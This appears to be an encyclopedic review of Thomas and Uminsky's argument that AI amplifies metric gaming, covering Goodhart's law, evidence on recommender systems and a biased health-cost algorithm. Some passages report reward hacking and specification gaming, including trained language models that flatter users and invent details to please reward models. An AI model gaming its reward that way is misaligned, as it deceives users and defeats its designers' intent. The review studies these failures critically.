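# Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky on metric gaming in AI

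## What do Thomas and Uminsky argue?

In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2020), Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky argue that AI is unusually good at optimizing whatever metric it is given, and that this causes harm because the metric is only a proxy for what people want. Both worked at the University of San Francisco when they wrote it. Thomas also helped build fast.ai, which teaches courses on machine learning. She first made the argument in a September 2019 blog post, *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, which already included most of the case studies. For the paper, she and Uminsky added academic sources and a set of remedies. The Ethics of Data Science Conference accepted it in 2020, and the journal *Patterns* published a version in 2022. This account follows the February 2020 preprint, whose wording may differ from the journal's.

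Thomas and Uminsky use "metric" to mean anything that someone can measure and express as a number, such as hours spent watching videos, a pupil's test score, or a model's error rate. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something hard or impossible to measure. Economists saw proxies fail in the early 1970s, when several central banks began targeting monetary quantities that had moved in step with inflation. In most cases the relationship then broke down, a pattern Charles Goodhart described in 1975. Goodhart's law is now usually quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Alignment researchers use the related term "specification gaming" when an AI system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers intended.

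### The argument and its four principles

People can rarely measure what they care about, so they measure a proxy, such as clicks for what readers like or arrests for crime. Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters to reduce a cost function, a number that summarizes its mistakes. Thomas and Uminsky therefore describe deep learning as "a process in which a measure is the target", which is the situation Goodhart's law warns about. Organizations chased metrics long before AI, but AI optimizes them more efficiently, which worsens any risk that came with chasing them. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) also argue, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, that how much the effect matters depends on how much optimizing power is applied to the proxy.

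Thomas and Uminsky draw four principles from their cases. One is that any metric is a proxy. Their example is a model that was meant to predict strokes but mostly identified people who use a lot of health care.

Thomas and Uminsky also argue that people will game metrics, especially powerful ones. The preprint's examples include essay-scoring software, teachers' test results and YouTube recommendations, but the most detailed is about hospitals in England and involves no AI. In the 2000s, these hospitals faced a waiting-time target for emergency departments. Some cancelled operations to free up staff, kept patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Officially, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but when Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood compared this with a patient survey, only 69% of patients reported waits that short. Patients can misremember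 how long they waited, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 21 points.

Metrics also favor the short term, because quarterly earnings and click rates are easier to measure than trust. The main example is Wells Fargo, where staff under pressure to sell each customer more products opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. The example is a slightly awkward fit, because the bank had chosen cross-selling as a sign of *long-term* customer relationships. The metric failed because employees faked the numbers, so the case supports the point about gaming at least as well.

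Thomas and Uminsky's last principle is that technology companies treat clicks and viewing time as preferences, yet collect this data in settings built to be addictive. They borrow the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's comparison to a school cafeteria that serves children junk food because they like sugar and salt, and loads the next plate as soon as they finish the last. They concede that this is true of today's internet, not of metrics in general. Their figures come from a 2019 crawl of about 11,000 shopping sites, which found misleading or obstructive designs on 11.1% of them. The crawl is decent evidence of manipulation in online shops, but it did not measure addiction or cover the video and social media sites that the principle is mostly about.

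### Three meanings of "metric"

Thomas and Uminsky use "metric" in three senses. In mathematics, a metric is a rule that assigns a distance d(p, q) to any two elements of a set. The distance is never negative, is zero only when p and q are the same, is equal in both directions, and obeys d(p, r) ≤ d(p, q) + d(q, r), so going through a third element is never shorter than going directly. The second sense is the training loss, which a learning algorithm tries to reduce, and the third is a business indicator, such as page views. Thomas and Uminsky grant that the mathematical and business senses are not identical but call them "very much linked".

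The metrics Thomas and Uminsky discuss are not really metrics in the mathematical sense. Watch time is not a distance between two things, and even some standard training losses break the rules for a distance. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is not symmetric. Their argument does not depend on the mathematical definition, so readers can ignore it.

The argument's shift from training loss to business indicator matters more. Suppose engineers at a video site train a model to predict how long each person will watch each video. The loss is the prediction error, and reducing it improves the forecast, which harms nobody by itself. Watch time becomes a target later, when the company decides to rank videos by the forecast. So the claim that AI makes a measure the target *by definition* is true of the loss but not of watch time.

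So the argument still holds, but it has to assume that companies aim their models at indicators like these. That assumption is easy to accept for large platforms, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, describe as mostly optimizing click-through rate, watch time and similar measures. Sometimes the assumption isn't needed, because engineers train a system directly on clicks or ratings as its reward.

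Thomas and Uminsky do not address a further gap, which Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. A trained model does not fully satisfy even its stated objective, because data are finite, models have limited capacity and training stops early. A company can therefore miss its goal both by choosing the wrong metric and by getting a model that does not quite optimize it.

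### From optimized to harmful

It is one thing to say that a proxy differs from the goal and another to say that optimizing it does damage. Manheim and Garrabrant separate four ways in which the relationship can fail:

- Regressional: picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors.
- Extremal: pushing the score far enough leads into territory where the old relationship no longer holds, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can register.
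- Causal: someone changes the metric without touching the goal, like a teacher who alters grades.
- Adversarial: other people with aims of their own exploit the metric.

The regressional kind has the simplest formula, M = G + error, where M is the metric and G the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental of the four and write that "it cannot be avoided". It is disputable whether this kind should be called Goodhart's law; *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether the original law was about anything like it. But it is the right case for testing the step from "optimized" to "harmful", because it assumes only Thomas and Uminsky's premise that every metric is a proxy.

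Eric Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, works through an example about medical trials. Let the true quality G of a treatment follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the trial add an independent error with the same distribution. The best guess of G from the measured score is then

E[G | M] = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)) = M / 2.

A treatment that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and the other 2 is luck. Anyone who expected a quality of 4 will be disappointed. But a treatment that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3, so the top scorer is still the best choice, and raising M still raises G. *Embedded Agency* (2019) therefore treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat ("just use Bayes!"), because one can discount the score and keep using it.

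Neyman next supposes that half the trials are much noisier, with an error whose standard deviation is 3. Scores from those trials must be discounted by 90%, so a score of 10 implies a quality of only 1. The noisy trials still fill the top of the ranking. Even in this mild case, an official who funds the ten highest-scoring trials will fund ten noisy ones, and would have done far better with the best of the precise trials.

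The effect of heavier optimization depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly extreme errors become rare. Suppose G lies between 0 and 1, and an option must score at least 100 to pass. An option with G = 1 needs an error of at least 99, and an option with G = 0 needs an error of at least 100. If errors are normal with variance 1, the good option is vastly more likely to pass. If they follow an exponential distribution with rate 1, it is about 2.7 times as likely to pass, and that ratio stays the same however high the threshold is. If they follow a heavy-tailed power law, the ratio shrinks toward 1 as the threshold rises. For a density that falls off as the error to the power of −3.5, the good option is only about 2.5% more likely to pass at a threshold of 100, so selection barely favors good options over bad ones.

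El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove the general versions. When the goal is bounded and the error is exponential, the expected goal rises and then levels off, which they call weak Goodhart. When the error follows a power law, the expected goal rises, then falls back to where it would have been without optimization. They call this strong Goodhart, and during the fall, a higher metric means a lower expected goal. They also derive a rough guide to how narrowly one can safely select. If metric and goal correlate at 0.9, which most people would consider excellent for a proxy, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%.

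The damage so far is limited. As long as the error is independent of the goal, a better option is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one. Selection can therefore waste effort and undo its own gains, but it cannot leave the expected value of the goal below its starting point. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023) call a return to the starting point "catastrophic", and a reader objected in the comments that this is not very bad.

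Optimizing a metric can leave things worse than not optimizing only if the metric's error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has its heaviest tail where the goal is worst, and the expected goal then falls without limit. But dependence alone is not enough to cause harm. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) let a normally distributed goal and error be correlated, and the goal still rises with the metric whenever the goal's variance exceeds the error's. In the normal case, the expected goal is a linear function of the metric, so it can fall as the metric rises only if the two were negatively correlated from the start, and nobody would have picked such a metric.

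Thomas and Uminsky's first principle, that metrics are proxies, implies only that optimizing a metric will give disappointing results. Their points about gaming and addictive environments are reasons to expect that a metric's error is not independent of how good the content is. A conspiracy video may keep people watching by telling them everyone else is lying, so what makes it bad also makes the error large. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a similar case, a recommender whose user drifts toward whatever the system has already shown. The measure they used to choose among 100,000 candidate algorithms underestimated this drift. It correlated with the true goal at 0.8, but the candidate it ranked highest scored 986 on that goal, while the best available scored 56,539. They present the result as only suggestive, which seems right for a toy model with one user and one dimension of taste.

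It is mostly unknown how often real errors look like this. The best measurements are of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas (Drake, not Rachel) and Garriga-Alonso sampled tens of thousands of scores from open reward models and found them consistent with light tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports the same for widely used models on ordinary prompts. But Kwa and colleagues add that independence "seems to be violated in practice", and a light tail is much less reassuring without it. Majka and El-Mhamdi list the tails of metrics in real applications as a subject for future study.

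"Fundamental" is therefore a fair word for the gap between metric and goal, since no choice of metric removes it, but it is too strong for the harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that Goodhart mechanisms do not imply that every proxy turns harmful, or that stronger optimization always makes things worse. Maier and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that the strong form is plausibly the default and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Which view is right may depend partly on how capable the system is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing an imperfect proxy brings about catastrophe, unless an astronomical amount of information went into the proxy. It also proves that a limited enough agent can use a crude proxy and still improve on the status quo. The recommenders and scoring software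 that Thomas and Uminsky write about are at the limited end of this range.

### The remedies

Thomas and Uminsky see value in measurement. "I am not opposed to metrics," Thomas wrote in 2019, and their preprint likewise says that data helps people test hypotheses and get beyond hunches. They recommend using several metrics, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people a system affects.

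Several metrics are harder to game than one. The law firm Clifford Chance stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including mentoring and quality of work. In the model above, if four metrics have independent errors, each as variable as the goal, an average score of 4 implies an expected goal of 3.2, compared with 2 for a single metric. Majka and El-Mhamdi recommend aggregation for this reason. But the gain vanishes if the errors are shared, as they would be for clicks, viewing time and return visits that all come from the same addictive site. Thomas and Uminsky tell readers not to combine the metrics into a single score, and they have the better case when the concern is gaming, because a published average is one more target.

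Interviews and other qualitative accounts can reveal harms that no metric tracks. Thomas and Uminsky quote the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who argues that nobody can know in advance everything users will experience, and so nobody can know in advance what to measure. Thomas and Uminsky also want the people affected to help design the metrics, not just be consulted afterward. In the 2019 post, Thomas remarks that most teachers could have predicted what would happen when they were judged on test scores. That is plausible, but the preprint presents no trial in which any of the three remedies reduced a measured harm in an AI system.

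### Thomas's posts of 2026

Thomas has since applied the argument to two new areas. In *I Don't Want a Learning Dashboard for My Child* (2026), she objects to software that splits a child's education into skills and tracks a score for each. She describes how her brother's middle school in Texas cancelled art, music and gym to make time for multiple-choice drills. She also cites a fall in the share of American nine-year-olds who read for fun almost daily, from 53% in 2012 to 39% in 2022, though testing is only one possible explanation. Thomas says AI often amplifies Goodhart's law, but nearly all the damage she describes came from paper tests and school policy, so the post supports her argument about metrics better than her claim about AI.

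*Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026) is about people who have AI write large amounts of code that they may never read. Thomas compares the experience to a slot machine that takes 20 cents, pays back 15 and plays a victory tune. Lines of code pile up and feel like progress. She cites a study by the evaluation group METR in which developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Those figures date from July 2025 and can't be used to judge how much today's tools help, but her point depends on the gap between how fast developers felt they were working and how fast they actually were.

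She also argues that developers tune language models to give answers people like, which encourages flattery and keeps users coming back. Approval is the proxy here, and it feeds directly into the training reward, so her claim is easier to test than most in the original paper. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained models against imperfect reward models and found that 41% to 66% of the gain in reward did not reflect real quality, which levelled off. One of the reward models gave higher scores to confident specifics, and in 97% to 100% of probes, the language models trained on it made up details about things that do not exist. Wang and colleagues had to rely on two further reward models to judge real quality.

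## Does the evidence from deployed systems support them?

Thomas and Uminsky use social media examples to make two claims about platforms that rank content by engagement (predicted clicks, viewing time, replies and similar behavior). The first is that this ranking gives people things they say they don't want, and the second is that it radicalizes them. Later research supports the first claim reasonably well for political posts on X (formerly Twitter) but gives little support to the second. Apart from one about essay-scoring software, the preprint's other cases are mostly about people gaming targets and are weak evidence about AI.

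### YouTube and radicalization

In 2012 Google explained on its blog that YouTube focused on watch time because it treated longer viewing as a sign that people liked what they found. Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer at the company, said this focus rewarded conspiracy theories because they keep people watching by turning them against other media. Chaslot had inside knowledge of the system, but he described a mechanism without showing how often it operates.

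He also collected 84,695 videos in one week of April 2019 and counted how many channels each one was recommended from. A video about the Mueller report from Russia Today, a Russian state outlet, was an extreme outlier. Thomas overstated the evidence in writing that this "strongly suggests" the outlet had gamed the algorithm. A video on the biggest news story of the month might collect recommendations from many channels without manipulation, and the preprint doesn't identify anything Russia Today did to get them. The video also had only about 55,000 views.

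For evidence of radicalization itself, Thomas and Uminsky rely on *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019), a study of 330,925 videos from 349 channels and more than two million recommendations. The researchers found that recommendations led easily from the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose group of contrarian commentators, to the "alt-lite", a milder neighbor of the white nationalist alt-right. They could reach alt-right videos only through YouTube's channel recommendations, not its video recommendations. They also found that people who commented on the milder channels were more likely to comment on alt-right ones later.

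So some people did move toward the extreme, but the audit can't show whether recommendations moved them. The audit may also have understated the problem. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) points out that it followed recommendations without any watch history, and so missed how a real user's viewing changes later recommendations.

Measuring the recommender's effect requires knowing what the same person would have watched with and without following its recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, came close to measuring this. They used the viewing histories of 125 real people, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels, who are rare. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched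 the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations, with one choosing the top video in the sidebar, another a random video from the sidebar, and the third a random video from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing than the person did, the opposite of what we would expect if recommendations pushed people toward partisan videos. The gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. On a partisanship scale where zero is neutral, the estimated gap ranged from 0.016 to 0.047, depending on the rule the bots followed. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lingered on the homepage.

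This is much better evidence than the 2019 audit, but it has two limits. The viewing histories date from October 2021 to December 2022, after YouTube substantially changed its recommender in 2019, so the results can't settle what the earlier system did. The method also counts whatever a person watched beyond the recommendations as their own preference, although years of earlier recommendations may have helped form it.

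Studies that use bots also can't measure whether recommendations change people's opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a site that looked like YouTube. In the first three, people chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Some got balanced recommendations, and others got a set in which three out of four videos shared the slant of the video they had just watched. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched, with conservatives choosing liberal videos 12 percentage points less often, but attitudes barely moved. The main exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, both in the same experiment. In the fourth experiment, some people watched a sequence of increasingly extreme videos, and Liu and colleagues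 again found no substantial effect.

Sessions averaged 23 minutes, so the experiments can't rule out effects that build up over years, or effects on a small number of vulnerable people. But they make it hard to believe that YouTube was radicalizing its users on a large scale. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation* (2026) reviews this research and describes an "amplification paradox" in which audits find recommenders promoting extreme content, but real users rarely watch it unless they already like it. The Russia Today video, which had many recommendations but a modest audience, may be a small example.

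### Experiments on social media feeds

Experiments on other platforms make the evidence harder to interpret. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no effect on political attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off might not undo its earlier effects. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

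Switching the algorithm off had no significant political effect, just as on Facebook. But among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Of those who switched, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. The algorithm also led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. That would explain the asymmetry, although people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways the survey didn't measure.

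This is a real political effect, and it makes the earlier null results less reassuring. Party loyalty and hostility toward the other party did not change, however, so it isn't radicalization in the usual sense. It is also unclear whether the engagement metric was responsible, because a platform's owner can shape a feed in other ways. Still, the tilt seems to predate Elon Musk's purchase of the company. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on about two million Twitter users, which found that the algorithm favored right-leaning politicians and news sources but not extreme groups. On TikTok, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports asymmetric partisan exposure in 323 experiments, but these used bots, so they could not measure any effect on opinion.

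Ranking can affect political hostility when researchers deliberately change how many hostile posts people see. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people. After a week, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Neither change had a significant effect on engagement, and hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. This counts against the simplest explanation, that platforms promote hostility because it increases engagement. But political posts in general got more engagement than other posts, and a third of the political posts people saw were hostile, so ranking by engagement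 could still spread hostility as a side effect.

The largest test so far had similar results. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people in a sample of 9,386 for six months, using five algorithms that favored constructive or bridge-building content. On average across the five algorithms, an index of hostility between parties fell by 0.03 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. So platforms could apparently reduce hostility a little with almost no loss of engagement. However, users reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being stayed the same.

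### What users say they want

Engagement ranking could depart from people's stated preferences without changing anyone's politics. The most direct test of whether it does comes from Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed people both sets in mixed order and asked about each tweet.

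The algorithm's picks expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Readers wanted its political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, but over all tweets they liked the algorithm's picks slightly more, by 0.06. A company that checked only average satisfaction would see the small overall gain and miss the failure on politics. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and people don't normally read tweets by rating 20 in a row.

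Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 X users about their basic values, such as caring, tradition and conformity, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values fairly well (average rank correlation 0.30), but the values the algorithm boosted correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) likewise reports that when posts are ranked by users' chosen values, their order is uncorrelated with their order in the engagement feed.

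Epstein and colleagues also suggest why. People mostly like and repost things that fit their values, but they often reply to argue. X's ranking formula has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so it can treat a user's habit of arguing with certain posts as a reason to show more of them. This is a convincing example of a bad proxy because it identifies a specific signal and explains why it misleads. The evidence is still thin, however. The behavioral data included only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism needs a causal test.

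Platforms could also rank by what people say they want, which *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young American adults, finds promising as a complement to engagement. But stated preference is a proxy too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked their tweets by it, anger and partisanship fell, mostly because tweets from the other side disappeared. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. The feed was more pleasant to read but possibly more one-sided, and Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics because of trade-offs like this.

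### How engagement can rise while users lose out

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give a simple model of how people can spend more time on something they value less. They compare this to eating potato chips at a party. The host sees the empty bowl, concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

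In the model, a user looks at a series of items. While the user is still interested, each item is worth v on average, and it costs W in time that could have gone to something else. After each item, the user stays interested with probability q. A user with perfect self-control would leave as soon as interest ran out. But each item also has a probability p of pulling the user impulsively on to the next one, interested or not. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". The average number of items viewed and the average net benefit to the user are

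items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the time when the user is interested. The second covers the time when the user gets nothing from the items but keeps scrolling. A user who expects the total benefit to be negative stays away altogether.

Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9. With no impulsive scrolling (p = 0), the user views 10 items and gains 5. If the platform switches to content with p = 0.8, the user views 14 items and gains only 1, so engagement rises by 40% while the benefit falls by 80%. If the platform instead keeps p at 0 and finds content that holds the user's real interest for longer, raising q to about 0.93, the user also views 14 items but gains 7. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish between these two cases.

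Raising p further makes sessions longer, until at p = 5/6 the user views 15 items and gains nothing. Above that value the user quits, and engagement, the company's main metric, drops from its maximum to zero with no earlier decline.

Moreish content isn't always bad in this model, since it may also be more enjoyable. If v rises with p as v = 1.5 + 0.5p, the benefit first increases from 5 to about 6.5 when p is 0.55. It then falls to zero at around p = 0.9, while sessions grow from about 11 items to more than 19. Engagement is therefore a good guide to benefit only until p reaches about 0.55.

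Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy. Thomas and Uminsky put much of the blame on addictive design and commercial pressure, but the model doesn't depend on either, because a well-meaning company that takes behavior as evidence of preference can make the same mistake. The model can't establish how large p is on any real platform. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some were happier. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, the ranked feed increased engagement without any significant change in well-being. Both results suggest that extra time on these sites isn't worth much to users, though neither shows that X's ranking made them worse off.

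### Teachers and essays

Thomas and Uminsky also cite a teacher in Washington, DC, whom the school system fired over test scores despite praise for "creative" and "motivating" teaching. They explain that cheating by other teachers can make an honest teacher look bad. Suppose a pupil deserves a score of 60, but last year's teacher altered it to 75. If this year's teacher raises the pupil to 65, the records show a fall of 10 points instead of a gain of 5.

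This is a good example of a corrupted metric harming someone who didn't game it. But people altered the scores by hand, and officials decided that teachers with low ratings should lose their jobs. A formula that turns test scores into ratings is AI only in a loose sense, and Thomas's description of teachers "being fired by an algorithm" leaves out most of what went wrong. The case also can't show whether the policy made teaching better or worse overall. An evaluation system can treat some teachers unjustly and still improve the average lesson, so finding out requires comparing how pupils fared with and without it.

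Essay scoring provides more relevant evidence. When Thomas and Uminsky wrote, at least 22 US states used software that graded essays mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling. These features correlate with quality in ordinary essays, but the software also gave high scores to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words. A human grader would notice that such an essay makes no sense, so automation removed a safeguard. This supports the claim that AI worsens the risks of a metric.

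Thomas and Uminsky also cite a 2018 report by Ramineni and Williamson for ETS, which runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. The ETS software gave essays from mainland China higher scores than expert human graders did. Thomas and Uminsky suggest that students may have memorized chunks of text. That is possible, but the difference in average scores would look the same if these students honestly wrote longer essays with more advanced words. The difference is better evidence that the software relied on an imperfect proxy than that anyone gamed it. It is also weak evidence about graders built on today's language models, because the ETS software graded on surface features.

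### Gaming without AI

The English hospital and Wells Fargo cases involved no AI. The hospital case has some of the preprint's best evidence of gaming, because a patient survey contradicted the official waiting times. Bevan and Hood compare the hospitals to Soviet factory managers, who knew that beating a target by too much would bring a harder one the next year. "A wise director fulfils the plan 105%", they quote, "but never 125%". If Soviet factories, English hospitals and an American bank all had this problem, it comes from attaching rewards and punishments to a number.

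These cases therefore support Thomas and Uminsky's general points about metrics, but not their claim that AI makes the problems with metrics worse. The cases may even be a poor guide to how AI fails, because the hospital managers and bank employees knew what their superiors wanted and faked it to protect themselves. A recommender that ranks videos by predicted watch time can do harm without any faking, by producing the viewing hours that the company asked for.

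A direct test of whether AI makes a metric more dangerous would keep the platform fixed and vary how hard the software optimizes for the metric. Comparing ranked feeds with chronological ones comes close. Ranking almost certainly increases engagement. According to *Bonsai* (2025), when Meta tried partly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Similar comparisons found that ranking showed Twitter users angrier political tweets, which they wanted less, and modestly shifted political opinion on X. These harms from optimizing engagement are measurable, but much smaller than the mass radicalization that Thomas and Uminsky feared.

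## What do fairness and sociotechnical researchers add?

Many of Thomas and Uminsky's cases are about people who game a metric. Fairness researchers have focused more on systems that measure the wrong thing from the start and harm some groups as a result.

The stroke model that Thomas and Uminsky mention failed in this way. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) looked for the entries in patients' medical records that best predicted a later stroke. Some of the strongest predictors made no medical sense, such as accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies. All of these entries show that the patient went to a doctor. The records identified only people who had sought care, received the right tests and ended up with a billing code for stroke, rather than everyone who had suffered one. People who lack insurance or can't take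 time off work are less likely to get that far, so the model mostly found people who use a lot of health care.

A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to offer stroke prevention would tend to miss people who rarely see a doctor. Habits of seeking care also differ between groups. Miller, Obermeyer and Mullainathan (2018) warn in *Measuring the Stability of EHR- and EKG-based Predictive Models* that a model trained on one group of patients may therefore predict poorly for another.

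### Health costs as a proxy for health needs

The best evidence of harm comes from a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools like it scored about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its extra-care program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

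Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, anemia and kidney function than White patients with similar scores.

The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its designers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible reasons for this difference, including transport, work, child care, distrust of doctors and discrimination.

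Their test for bias is whether patients with the same score have the same average outcome regardless of race:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

where R is the risk score and Y is the outcome. The algorithm roughly passes if Y is cost and clearly fails if Y is illness. A company that tested it only against the outcome it was predicting would have found almost nothing wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

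| What the model predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those with risk scores above the 97th percentile, to 26.7%. Obermeyer and colleagues also estimate, from a simulation, that removing the bias would raise that share from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation swapped patients using their actual illnesses, information no algorithm has in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve.

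The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to predict a mix of health and cost instead, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This was an experiment, not a result from hospitals using the new version, and it judged the new target partly by a measure the target already included. The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy and, like the stroke data, includes only what doctors diagnose. If Black patients go undiagnosed more often, the real gap is larger than reported.

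This harm did not require anyone to game a metric. Predicting cost was standard in the industry, and the designers had sensible reasons for it, since one aim of the programs was to save money. Goodhart's law describes what went wrong poorly, because cost was already a biased measure of need before anyone made it a target.

Stricter selection can still make such a bias worse. Suppose two groups have the same normal distribution of need, with variance 1, and cost equals need plus an independent normal error with variance 1. In the second group, cost is also 0.5 lower at every level of need. A cutoff that admits 45% of the first group admits 32% of the second. A stricter cutoff that admits 3% of the first group admits only 1.3% of the second, so people in the second group are less than half as likely to get help, even though the two groups are equally needy.

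### Testing whether a measure is valid

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms in the fairness literature come from mismatches like this one. They borrow their terms from the social sciences. A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as a patient's need for care or a teacher's effectiveness. To measure one, people have to link it to things they can observe, and every such link is an assumption. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting measurement captures the construct. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects:

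- Face validity: the measurements look plausible.
- Content validity: the measure covers everything relevant to the construct and nothing else.
- Convergent validity: it agrees with other measures that researchers have already validated.
- Discriminant validity: it doesn't pick up some other construct by accident.
- Predictive validity: it predicts related outcomes that played no part in building it.
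- Hypothesis validity: it supports what people already have good reason to believe about the construct.
- Consequential validity: using it has acceptable effects on the world.

A measure should also be reliable, giving similar results when the construct hasn't changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next under a formula based on pupils' test scores. His teaching can hardly have changed that much. Britain's Universal Credit system failed similarly by adding up a claimant's wages over a month that began on the date of the claim. Someone who received £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to have earned £2,000 in a month, and so lose benefits. Moving the start date by a few days would have revealed the error.

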